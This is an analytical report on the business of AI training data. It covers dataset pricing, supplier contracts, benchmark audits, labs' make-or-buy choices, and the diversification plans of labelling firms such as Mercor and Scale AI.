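The seller earns more by offering only the complete dataset at 0.30. A and B gain exactly that much by going from 70% to 100%, so all three types buy and revenue is 0.30. If the price rose to 0.35, A and B would not buy and revenue would fall to 0.21.

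Huang and colleagues prove that a single price for complete data is best in a wider class of cases. The condition is 3f(x) + x·∇f(x) ≥ 0, where x is a buyer's pair of error rates and f(x) is the density of buyers with those rates. This means that if both error rates double, the density can fall by at most a factor of eight. An even spread of buyers easily satisfies this. In that case, the share of buyers who gain at least p from the complete dataset is 1 − 4p², so a seller who charges p earns p(1 − 4p²) per potential buyer. The best price is about 0.29, at which two-thirds of potential buyers buy.

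The model has one seller, who can supply any dataset at no cost, including one that corrects every mistake. Buyers pay before they see the data and don't care who else has it. Labelling firms work under very different conditions. Mercor, for example, has several competitors and large contractor costs. If removing the last few errors requires the most expensive experts, a partial dataset may be more profitable than a complete one. Labs ask for samples, and the premium for exclusive deals suggests they care a lot about what their rivals can buy.

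The zero-cost assumption is more reasonable for a dataset that already exists, so the model fits off-the-shelf sales better than custom work. Even in off-the-shelf sales, competition could push the price well below the monopoly level. The more useful lesson for a labelling firm is that cut-down versions may compete with its best product, because the firm can't see or control how a lab uses them.

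### What the contracts say

The agreements between frontier labs and their suppliers are confidential, but some firms publish standard terms. Under Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024), the customer owns the output, which also counts as the customer's confidential information. That should prevent Scale from selling the same data to another lab. But the agreement lets Scale use both the output and the customer's own material to improve its products, including its machine-learning models.

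Under Scale AI's terms, the customer owns the output but can't resell it to an unrelated company, and needs Scale's consent to publish it. Scale's terms for US government buyers also give the customer ownership.

Under Appen's older template, by contrast, each order is supposed to say whether the data is "assigned" to the customer or only "licensed", and if the wording is unclear, the data is licensed. Appen or its supplier then remains the owner, and the customer may use the data within its own group of companies. The licence is non-exclusive, so it does not reserve the data for that customer.

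Even when Appen assigns the copyright to the customer, the customer grants Appen a permanent licence in return. One clause lets Appen sublicense and distribute the assigned work, with no stated limit on the purpose. Another grants a similar licence for improving Appen's services and for internal research. Read literally, the first clause could let Appen resell data that the customer owns, though the contract's confidentiality rules may prevent this.

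These documents are better evidence of what sellers want than of what the big labs accept. Any separately signed agreement overrides Scale's terms, and a lab spending $100 million a year can afford lawyers to negotiate one. It would probably insist on owning custom data and might strike out the supplier's right to train on it. A smaller customer is more likely to accept the standard wording.

Labs and suppliers sometimes agree that a dataset can be resold. Chirag Mahapatra, the Mercor vice-president, told 硅星人 that labs and suppliers design some datasets together for one lab's use, while the supplier can deliver others to several labs. He didn't say how much of Mercor's revenue comes from each kind.

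### Off-the-shelf data as a business

Mercor advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in its catalogue. The largest featured sets contain 12,000 software-repair tasks, 10,000 command-line tasks and 3,558 web-search tasks. Mercor promises labs that they can start training in days instead of months. It will also extend many of the datasets through custom projects, so a cheap first licence can lead to a larger order.

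Mercor doesn't list prices, but the range in Barber and Denain's interviews, $200 to $2,000 a task, allows a rough estimate. At those prices, one licence for all 50,000 tasks would cost $10 million to $100 million. Selling the whole catalogue once would therefore bring in at most about what Mercor billed in an average month in the first half of 2026. The effect on profit could be larger, because licensing tasks that already exist costs almost nothing extra. Licences worth $50 million would add as much gross profit as roughly $150 million of custom work at Mercor's present margin.

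Each lab needs a set of tasks only once, so a firm can sell the set only as many times as there are labs that want it, and few companies train models on this scale. 硅星人 reports that after delivering data on one branch of law, a supplier has to move on to another branch to sell to the same lab again.

Data also loses value as models improve. Barber and Denain report that a lab might drop a task once its model solves it in around 70% of attempts, because there is little left to learn. Suppose the four labs in the first example buy six months apart, and the dataset's value halves between sales. They pay $0.6 million, $0.3 million, $0.15 million and $0.075 million, a total of $1.125 million. The firm's profit falls from $1.4 million to $0.125 million. The firm needs to sell quickly or find weaker labs for which the old tasks are still difficult.

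The blogger andersonbcdefg doubts that even quick sales will remain profitable. In a post advising people not to found RL environment companies, he says that making ten environments a year and selling each to five labs would be an excellent business at current prices. But he expects unemployed programmers, helped by AI, to flood the market with competing environments. Prime Intellect also hosts free ones, so paid environments have to be noticeably better. Once models have learned a skill, they can also produce practice material for it themselves, which drives the value of the original data towards zero.

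I find the argument about depreciation more convincing than the one about free competition. Barber and Denain quote a lab researcher complaining that many website clones are buggy and useless, and simple copies are presumably the easiest for newcomers to make. One interviewee put a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000, compared with about $20,000 for an ordinary website. A good replica is expensive enough to discourage some competitors. Its seller can also add hundreds of new tasks as the old ones become too easy, so the environment may keep its value longer than the tasks first sold with it.

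Several datasets in Mercor's catalogue share a name with a well-known public test, such as BrowseComp or Terminal-Bench. This makes them easy to sell, because labs publish their scores on such tests, but it may also shorten their useful life. If every lab trains on similar tasks, scores rise together and no longer distinguish one model from another, and labs move on to a different test.

### What remains after the data is gone

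A firm that hands over everything it makes still keeps its list of experts, its methods and what it learned on the job. Foody writes that Mercor's work for labs and for ordinary companies uses the same expert network, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that each side improves the other. Invisible describes its network and process as its lasting advantage. Even andersonbcdefg thinks that connecting labs with experts is probably the only sustainable business here, though he calls it a grinding one that can collapse overnight.

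The list of experts may be the least valuable part of what a labelling firm holds. Mercor says it has more than five million experts, but they can also sign up with its competitors. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, whereas managing them and controlling quality is. Quality control includes designing tasks that the model usually but not always fails, and several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. The automatic check also needs many rounds of testing to make sure a model can't score well without doing the work.

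This knowledge can be worth a lot even if the customer owns every task. In the earlier example of financial tasks, the lab rejected one in five, which cut the firm's gross margin to 17%. Suppose the firm learns from that project which analysts do careful work and which instructions confuse them, and the rejection rate on the next project falls to one in twenty. Each accepted task would then cost the firm about $526 instead of $625, and its gross margin would rise to 30% without it reselling any data.

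This kind of learning could explain the rise in Mercor's margin since 2025, but so could a change in the mix of projects or lower pay for contractors. Palazzolo is more sceptical, writing in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that these companies seem to lack any long-term defence against competitors.

Cai thinks the asset worth building is an ongoing connection to a working business. A dataset bought from a failed startup is a fixed record, whereas an operating company makes new decisions every day and later finds out which were right. A labelling firm with access to those decisions and their outcomes could keep making new tasks as models improve. But it would need the company's permission to sell the tasks, and the company might prefer to keep the data for its own models.

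The labs are learning too, because each can compare the work of all its suppliers and measure which data improved its model. Cai says each lab uses 20 to 30 suppliers because it doesn't trust any one of them to maintain quality as orders grow. A supplier sees mainly its own projects, so unless the lab shares its results, the supplier may know how to get a task accepted without knowing whether the data improved the model.

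## Will AI developers keep buying or make the data themselves?

A labelling firm's skill at finding experts and checking their work is valuable only while labs can't do the same job as well or as cheaply themselves. Foody expects the hardest tasks to need people for years, but Mercor also needs labs to keep hiring those people through an outside firm. Labs could recruit the experts directly, or use models to do most of the experts' current work. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how soon either will happen.

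### When it pays to buy

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies employ people when they could buy every piece of work on the market. He answered that using a market is costly because a buyer has to find suppliers, agree prices and write contracts. Managing employees is costly too, so a company should do a job itself only when that costs less than buying it.

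Oliver Williamson worked out which jobs companies are likely to buy from suppliers and which they are likely to do themselves. Buying suits occasional work that a contract can describe and the buyer can check on delivery. A company with a steady need can spread the cost of its own team over many jobs. If quality is hard to check, a supplier paid per item can profit by working less carefully, while a salaried employee gains less from doing so. The same reasoning favours doing confidential work in-house, since a lab may never find out that a supplier has leaked something.

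If an expert earns $100 an hour, a labelling firm with a gross margin of 33%, about what Mercor earns, charges the lab about $150. Employing the expert directly costs the lab the same per useful hour if it has suitable work only two-thirds of the time, before it pays any recruiters or managers. Most experts seem to work far less than that. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody says that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter. That averages a little over six hours a week for each of its roughly 30,000 contractors.

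A lab can avoid paying for idle time by hiring its own part-time contractors, but it then has to do the recruiting, scheduling and checking that the supplier's margin paid for. The biggest customers have the most to gain from leaving their suppliers. A lab that spends $300 million a year with suppliers at this margin is paying about $100 million for these services, which would fund a large in-house department.

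The table applies this reasoning to the goods that labelling firms sell.

| Good | Need | Ease of specifying and checking | What an order could reveal | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Often steady | Easy, if several people label the same item | Little | Buy, or use a model |
| Written demonstrations | Changes with the subject | Moderate; an expert has to read them | The model's weak subjects | Buy |
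| Preference comparisons | Steady | Hard, because tastes differ | Answers from unreleased models | Make, using the lab's own users where possible |
| Rubrics | Changes with the subject | Hard; a missing criterion is easy to overlook | The model's weak subjects | Buy the experts' time, check in-house |
| RL environments | Occasional for copies of websites, steady for code | Easy for the look of a website, hard for the check of success | Research plans, if the tasks involve AI research | Buy the copies, make the sensitive tasks |
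| Evaluations | Occasional | Hard | Private test questions | Make the private ones |
| Egocentric video and teleoperation | Steady | Easy to see what happened, hard to know if it helps | Little, unless the robot is new | Either |

AI developers have good reason to buy copies of websites rather than make them. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, often at about $20,000 each, and can reuse them for later models. The total is several million dollars, which is too little to justify building a department to make them in-house.

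Rubrics are a harder case, because labs need them irregularly but their quality is hard to check. Labs often split the job. 硅星人 describes suppliers finding the people and tasks while the labs keep control of quality. OpenAI has a private platform, Feather, for contractors' work, and Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic makes its suppliers build environments to Anthropic's technical specifications. If this split becomes normal, suppliers will mainly do recruitment, the part of the job competitors can copy most easily.

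### How faulty tasks get past careful checking

SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark that OpenAI stopped using this year, had been checked far more than most purchased data. Each problem gives a model a description of a bug, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept the best 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains what went wrong.

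OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that were difficult for its model, and impossible problems are bound to be among them. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%. Some of those may be faulty too, but since o3 solved them consistently, their tests are more likely to be too lenient than too strict.

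In 49 of the 82 faulty problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description. Another 26 problems had tests for features that the description didn't mention, and the last seven had other faults. A model trained on tasks like these loses points for correct work and may learn to guess what the tests check for.

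OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test made by Scale AI, but later audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

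By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. The agents were worst at spotting this fault. They found it in only 4.1% of tasks, while the engineers found it in 9.4%.

Both tests reuse old work from public software projects, so their fault rates are a poor guide to those of the tasks that labs buy. A lab buying coding tasks still has to check for the same faults, and it can rarely assign five engineers to each task.

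Some suppliers also exploit weak checks. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese data trade, relays a 硅星人 report about a Beijing developer that ordered 100,000 legal, medical and programming items at 50 yuan each. Subcontractors passed the order down until students were doing the work for 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. Labs usually inspect 3% to 5% of a delivery, so the suppliers polished the first 5% and filled in the rest with scripts. A random sample of the same size would have exposed the scripted items.

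### Testing data by training on it

Even a dataset without mistakes may not improve a model. Many buyers look through the data or try it on a very small model. Z Finance reports that one lab may praise a batch that another finds useless. The Chinese labs that have started running ablations reportedly test one supplier's data at a time and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help.

An ablation also lets a lab compare value for money. In this invented example, a lab tests two sets of financial tasks. The computing costs are based on Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task.

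| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,000 | 300 |
| Purchase price | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Computing for training | $2.4 million | $720,000 |
| Gain on the lab's private test | 6 points | 9 points |
| Purchase price per point gained | $50,000 | $67,000 |
| Total cost per point gained | $450,000 | $147,000 |

Dataset A is cheaper if the lab ignores the cost of computing, but with that cost included, dataset B costs a third as much per point. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* uses this kind of reasoning to predict that labs will spend much more on each task. Mechanize makes elaborate tasks, so it would gain if they did. The argument also assumes that a model learns more from expensive tasks, which the lab has to confirm with the ablation.

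A's gain of 6 points may be partly luck. If the private test has 400 questions and the model scores around 50%, each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3.5, so chance could explain the whole gain. With 1,600 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.8, and the gain would be fairly convincing. Results also vary between training runs, so a careful lab would repeat the runs, which adds to the cost.

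Datasets can overlap as well. If A and B together raise the score by only 10 points, a lab that already owns B would gain one point from A, at a total cost of $2.7 million. This may be why labs disagree about what the same batch is worth. As Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out, the value of data depends on what else the buyer has.

Good suppliers should welcome ablations, which measure how each supplier's data affects a model. Several people in the Chinese data trade told Z Finance that a supplier's main advantage is knowing someone who controls a lab's budget and learning what the lab wants next two weeks before competitors do. That advantage will shrink if the lab runs ablations.

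### What the labs are doing

At the start of 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI was building its own human data team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. Elon Musk's xAI has recruited its own "AI tutors" since it launched. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs were doing "substantially more" of this work themselves. The labs' reasons include avoiding suppliers' profit margins, keeping their training plans secret and, for tasks that involve AI research, having better experts on staff.

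Anthropic has relied more on buying. It has been the first customer of dozens of new environment companies, and Kourabi and Patel think it wants many of them to compete so that prices fall. Google needs fewer imitations of office software because it already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, but Kourabi and Patel expect internal politics to slow its use of data from these products.

Google has also brought a supplier's staff in-house. In August it was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, which had about 35 people, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026). Under the proposed terms, Google would get a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology, and some of Mechanize's staff would join Google to help build and evaluate models, according to *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (Bianews, 2026). Google completed the deal in September,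 according to a Business Insider report cited in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026).

The price was three times Mechanize's valuation earlier in the year, which suggests that knowing how to build good environments is extremely valuable. But Google chose to acquire the people who knew how rather than keep ordering environments from them. The deal may encourage founders of environment companies, but it is less encouraging for firms with thousands of contractors, because a lab couldn't absorb their networks so easily.

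ByteDance, by contrast, has switched to buying large amounts of data from outside over the past year and a half, even though its apps produce huge amounts of data and it had its own labelling operation, according to Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026). One reason is that it now needs records of how people do their jobs, which videos and news feeds don't provide.

Some Chinese AI labs buy data for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. An industry insider told Z Finance that ByteDance's video team makes excellent data because senior people work on it themselves. The insider said the language-model teams haven't copied this because their staff win promotion with research papers and new model designs. A purchasing manager said labs had approved large data budgets and couldn't easily buy more chips, so they spent the money on data. Using outside suppliers also makes a lab less directly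 involved in collecting material with copyright or privacy problems.

Demand of this kind could disappear quickly if budgets tighten or labs start to reward data work, and there are signs that labs have started to do so. In September, Tencent put its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, in charge of its AI data department. People familiar with DeepSeek told 硅星人 that 90% of the lab's researchers work on data, and that teams can label data while they wait for chips. Labelling during that time is cheap because the lab is already paying the researchers.

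None of this has reduced suppliers' total sales so far. Mercor's annualized revenue has roughly quadrupled since the end of 2025, while OpenAI was building its own team. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much more data the company would have bought without that team.

### How much of the work models can do

Models already do most of the grading. UniPat's ExpertEval, a 2026 test built from the judgements of medical, financial and legal experts, has 3,213 cases with about 22 criteria each. If a lab trained on a set of that size and the model attempted each case 64 times, grading the attempts would require about 4.5 million judgements, which would take people 75,000 hours at a minute each.

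Automatic grading made rubrics useful, which created paid work writing them. It didn't take grading work away from experts, because no lab would have paid them for all those hours. Kourabi and Patel reported in January that people still wrote most rubrics, though a startup called the LLM Data Company was trying to have models do it. OpenAI still uses trained human reviewers for GDPval, its test of professional work.

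Synthetic data, meaning examples that a model writes, has replaced more human work. Many Chinese teams spent the past two years training on answers from stronger models. Z Finance reports that this quickly took them to 80% or 90% of the best models' performance at very low cost. Progress then stalled, partly because foreign labs restricted access and partly because a model can't overtake another just by imitating it. The Chinese labs turned to outside suppliers and found too few good ones, since hardly anyone had invested in networks of experts while imitation was working.

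Some suppliers used large numbers of accounts to query foreign models, tidied up the models' reasoning and sold it as premium data. Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher quoted by Z Finance, thinks almost all the small startups sell synthetic data with at most a quick human check. A lab can easily make such data itself, so these sellers are the most likely to lose their customers.

The leading labs have no stronger model to imitate, but they can still produce new examples where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas accept that computing can replace some real data in this way, but not the variety needed for unusual cases and unfamiliar fields. How much it can replace is unsettled.

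Coding shows how far the automation of whole tasks can go. SWE-rebench searches public software projects for past repairs and turns them into exercises. According to Kourabi and Patel, it starts with 450,000 proposed code changes and discards those with poor descriptions or no tests. A language model then works out how to install each program. The system runs the tests and keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the original repair, all the failed tests pass afterwards, and the repair breaks nothing else. This leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the proposed changes.

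A related system, SWE-smith, uses a model to add new bugs to working programs, so it doesn't need a record of old repairs. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 a task, buying that many would have cost about $5 million to $49 million.

These systems still depend on work that programmers did for other reasons, including writing the tests. The final check confirms that the tests accept the original repair, but not that they accept other correct ones. Overly strict tests were the most common fault in OpenAI's first audit. Few other professions have public archives of finished work that a program can check, so a lab that wants tasks about contract negotiations or medical care still has to find people who do that work.

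### Fewer hours per task, but perhaps more tasks

Total spending on data can rise even as automation reduces the human hours in each task, if labs buy enough extra tasks or move on to harder ones. Lower prices alone probably won't cause that rise. The task at the beginning of this report took five hours of work and cost the lab $750. If models did four-fifths of the work, the price might fall to $150. But the lab also spends about $2,400 on computing to train on the task, so its total cost would fall by only 19%, from $3,150 to $2,550.

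A lab with $31.5 million to spend could previously buy and train on 10,000 tasks, paying suppliers $7.5 million. It could now afford about 12,350 tasks, but suppliers would receive only $1.9 million. The lab's total budget would have to quadruple for suppliers to receive $7.5 million again. That is possible, since OpenAI's projected research computing budget for 2026, about $19 billion, is roughly twice last year's, and two years of growth at that pace would make up the loss.

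Harder tasks could make up the shortfall sooner. If a lab moves its experts to 20-hour tasks once models can handle five-hour ones, suppliers may bill more than before. Spending also depends on how many fields labs want to cover. Model trainers told 硅星人 that 10,000 to 100,000 good items can be enough to make a model quite strong in one field. At the same range of prices, that would cost each lab $2 million to $200 million per field. Mercor estimates that labs have obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need, but it has an interest in a low figure.

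Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this expert work matters much. In an August 2026 debate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt argued that training environments have improved mainly because labs know better what to build and use AI to build it, and that undoing the last two doublings of human expert data wouldn't make a huge difference. Greenblatt also guessed that labs spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data.

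The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that oil is only 1.5% of the economy, but that the economy would stop without it. He thinks it would have been very difficult to make 2022's models good at coding without human experts, and pointed to the price of Mechanize as evidence that labs agree.

Patel and Greenblatt could both be right, because Patel is talking about having no expert data and Greenblatt about having less. Greenblatt's claim matters more to labelling firms. Two doublings are a factor of four, so if he is right, labs could cut their purchases by three-quarters without losing much. Labs keep buying more data, though, which counts against his claim. The Cognitive Revolution puts spending on training data at over $1 billion a year for each leading Western lab, although its guest was the head of Labelbox. But when data costs a tenth or a twentieth as much as computing, a lab has little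 reason to find out which purchases it could do without.

Revenue figures alone can't show whether developers will keep buying data or make it themselves, because they combine hours, pay and margins. The number of paid expert hours, both at suppliers and in the labs' own teams, would also help.

| Suppliers' expert hours | Labs' own expert hours | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Demand for human work is growing faster than automation reduces it |
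| Falling | Rising | Labs are taking the work in-house |
| Rising | Falling | Labs are outsourcing more |
| Falling | Falling | Models are replacing experts, or labs have cut back for other reasons |

Foody says Mercor's hours are still growing at an accelerating rate. Mercor is gaining customers from competitors, so its hours may be rising faster than the industry's. The labs don't publish their own hours. If hours fell while spending rose, suppliers would be selling more software and ready-made data, or paying higher rates to fewer experts. The hours needed for each accepted task would show how quickly automation is advancing, provided the tasks stayed equally difficult.

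Ablations could answer the question more directly. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are training one set of models on current data with the best methods of each year since 2019, and another with current methods on each year's data. This should show how much of the progress came from data, but not how much of that data needed paid experts. A lab could find that out by replacing the expert-made tasks in its training mix with machine-made ones while using the same amount of computing. If the model did just as well in subjects like law and medicine, the lab would have a strong reason to stop buying expert-made tasks.

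## Can labelling firms find other customers and products?

If the labs do more of this work themselves, labelling firms will need other income. Some are looking for new customers for their existing service. A firm that has written tax exercises for OpenAI can write similar ones for Tencent, though each new order will still require more expert hours. Others want to sell a product of their own, such as software that reviews tax returns for a yearly subscription. A product can keep earning money after the firm has built it, but it requires different staff and may compete with what the firm's customers sell.

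### Chinese developers

Appen has replaced many of its customers but remains almost as dependent on a few. According to its accounts, its China division, which increasingly serves model developers, brought in 13% of revenue in 2023 and 64% in the first half of 2026. But total revenue fell, and five customers still supply about two-thirds of it.

American firms also sell in China. Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with them. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got this figure from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on market-size estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is only a guess. It also covers all data services, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that there is no separate estimate for RL environments.

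Reported sales are much smaller than the $500 million estimate. Roko's Basilisk reports that Chinese labs supplied about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter and at least $50 million of AfterQuery's recurring revenue. Even if Mercor earned two-thirds of its first-half revenue in the second quarter, 2% of that quarter's revenue would be about $8 million, or $33 million a year. Together, the two firms would account for about a sixth of the estimate. Surge, Turing and smaller sellers may supply the rest, or the estimate may be too high.

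Mercor wants more of this business. It has hired an engagement manager for the region, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it will open an Asian office next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers. If it captured a fifth of the $500 million, it would gain $100 million a year, or 5% of its annualized revenue in June. It would still depend on the American labs, and it would still be selling the same service to the same type of customer.

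Chinese labs have cheaper suppliers at home. Alibaba's Siriser platform and ByteDance's Xpert pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $74) for tasks that can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). The platforms also keep broad rights to reuse the work. An American firm that pays its experts $100 an hour can't match those prices. It probably has more to offer a lab that wants knowledge of American finance or law, or of what the leading American labs consider good training data.

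This last attraction also worries American politicians. In August Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, said that data firms should stop working for Chinese labs if they want US government contracts. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, named Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as the firms reported to have done such work. Surge looks especially exposed because the US Army and Air Force have been customers. China's Global Times took the warning as a sign of American anxiety and pointed out that one of the firms got only about 2% of its revenue from China (*Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, carried by People's Daily Online, 2026).

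Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the American government could stop the sales under existing law, and that policymakers have restricted chip exports while ignoring the companies that sell data. Two House committees recommended in November that Congress examine the trade. So far there have been only warnings and recommendations, but a firm that opens an Asian office next year has to consider that the sales that are its main reason for being there could become illegal.

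Scale refuses to sell to Chinese labs. Fenkell (2026) writes in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that Scale has turned down revenue because of this policy, without saying how much, and wants other military suppliers to adopt it. Scale works for the Defense Department, so it would benefit if the government held its competitors to the same policy. Fenkell's commercial argument is harder to dismiss. Training data reflects the priorities of the lab that ordered it, and American labs want to know that their suppliers aren't helping a Chinese rival.

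Suppose one American lab supplies 20% of a firm's revenue and all its Chinese customers supply 2%, at the same margin. The Chinese work isn't worth having if it raises the yearly chance of losing the American lab by more than ten percentage points. Mercor could therefore leave China without losing much if it had to. AfterQuery, with at least $50 million at stake, would find leaving much harder.

### What Mercor expects from ordinary companies

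Mercor's main plan is to sell to start-ups and large companies. It forecasts that these customers will bring in more of its revenue than model developers by 2028, and that developers will supply less than a third of it by 2030. Mercor's fundraising material reportedly lists the financial firms Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers.

Customers other than model developers supplied about 9% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $55 million. That is already more than Mercor's total annualized revenue at the end of 2024, which was $34.6 million. But for revenue from these customers to match revenue from the labs in two years, its annual growth multiple would have to be more than three times as large. The table shows the growth Mercor would need in both 2027 and 2028 for the two to be equal, assuming the 91-to-9 split holds for all of 2026.

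| Lab revenue each year | Other revenue has to multiply each year by | Total revenue in 2028, compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% | 2.5 | 1.2 times |
| Stays flat | 3.2 | 1.8 times |
| Grows 50% | 4.8 | 4.1 times |
| Doubles | 6.4 | 7.3 times |

Mercor would meet the forecast most easily if its business with the labs shrank, which its investors don't want, so the share alone is a poor measure of success. If Mercor meets the 2028 target, the 2030 target is less demanding, because other revenue would then have to grow only about 41% faster than lab revenue each year.

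Mercor had a similar plan a year ago. TBPN Digest's *Mercor raises $350M Series C at $10B valuation* (2025) reported that its revenue came mostly from about a dozen large labs, and that it expected every major company to need custom training for its AI agents. The labs still dominated by mid-2026, as the 91% figure shows. That doesn't mean the plan has failed, because lab orders were growing so fast that even a successful new business would have remained a small share of the total.

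Mercor starts by building each company a custom benchmark from that company's own work, as Riley explains, and training starts from the results. Foody recommends that companies take an open model, one they can download and modify, and train it themselves at much lower cost than a frontier lab. A company might do this first to cut costs and later to train models for its own customers. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures also expects demand to shift towards companies as open models improve.

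Whether this saves money depends on the customer's volume and the lab's price. A hypothetical insurer that processes 2 million claims a year and pays a lab $0.50 for each would spend $1 million a year. It could pay Mercor $600,000 for a benchmark and training, then run its own model at $0.20 a claim. That would save $600,000 a year and recover the cost in one year. An insurer with a tenth as many claims would need ten years. If the lab halved its price, the first insurer would save only $100,000 a year and need six years to recover the cost.

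Scale's advice to governments gives another reason to doubt that companies will buy much training data. In *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, Mohamed recommends leaving the model as it is in most cases and improving the software around it, and expects cheaper models to handle tasks within about a year that only the most expensive ones can do today. Retraining makes sense only when very sensitive work has to run on a small model on the customer's own computers, or when no leading model can do the job with better software alone. Otherwise, the customer needs no training data once the system reaches its target score.

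This is striking advice from a company that sells training data. Mohamed is writing about public agencies, but a bank or hospital could reach the same conclusion. If so, Mercor would still sell tests, which need experts to write tasks and rubrics, but fewer of the large training sets that follow. A test might need a few hundred tasks, whereas labs buy thousands at a time.

### Scale's move into deployment

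Scale has gone furthest towards deployment, which means getting AI systems to work inside a customer's organisation. Its data business was in difficulty before Meta's investment drove customers away. The Information reported that Scale had missed its revenue and profit targets in 2024. When Scale cut staff in July 2025, its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told employees that the company had expanded its generative AI unit too quickly. GovTech reports that Scale planned at the same time to hire many more people for its enterprise and government units.

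Scale's next chief executive, Francis deSouza, started in August 2026 and came from Google, where he sold cloud services to companies. Scale's customers now include EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the Defense Department, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). It has also signed the law firm Simpson Thacher, and Combs reports in *Scale AI establishes Dubai office* (2026) that it has expanded into the Gulf.

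Mohamed divides the systems such customers buy into eight parts. Suppose a planning office wants help with permit applications. It needs its regulations and records organised, instructions for the model, and a way to find the right rule for each application. It also needs software that plans the steps and retries failures, tools that connect the model to the office's existing systems, settings that balance cost against speed, and a set of test cases with rubrics. The eighth part is the model, the only one that comes from a lab.

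Most of the improvement can come from ordinary, repeated work on these parts. Mohamed says that revising the instructions while keeping the same model typically raises an early version's test score from around 70% to the high 80s or low 90s. The largest expense is usually connecting the system to the customer's databases and security rules, and the smallest is usually the fee for the model.

This makes deployment a good business, but it may not give Scale a product. Under the terms Mohamed recommends, the agency owns or controls the seven parts built for it. If Scale follows that advice, it keeps its experience and any general software it reuses, much as a labelling firm does after delivering custom data. Scale also sells its own software, including Donovan and the Scale GenAI Platform, which Contrary Research lists as its two products for applying AI. The split of a typical contract between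 this software and engineers' time would show how far Scale has moved from services to products.

Scale has not published separate revenue for the two businesses, so the projection that applications will overtake data by early 2028 is hard to interpret. If Scale reaches its target of $1 billion, applications could overtake data by growing to a little over $500 million. They could also overtake it at $300 million if data sales fell to $290 million, which would be a serious decline for a company that took in $870 million in 2024. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reports that deSouza sees the applications business as an addition rather than a change of direction, but concludes that the appointment points to a change from AI infrastructure to helping businesses deploy AI. Faisal reports that when Scale cut jobs from its frontier data team in December, a spokesperson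 said the company was still investing in that business.

### Deeptune and reusable environments

In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. The purchase gave Mercor something closer to a product, because it can use the same copy of an accounting program for a lab and for several companies. Riley reports that some of Mercor's post-training for companies now runs on Deeptune's software.

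Mercor's profit depends on how much work each new customer needs. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that a good copy of Slack would cost about $300,000 to build. At that cost, if ten companies each paid $60,000 to use a copy unchanged, Mercor would take in $600,000 and have $300,000 left. If it had to spend another $40,000 adapting the copy for each company, it would lose $100,000. Foody writes that an agent has to know how a particular company does a task as well as how people do it in general, which suggests that adaptation will often be necessary.

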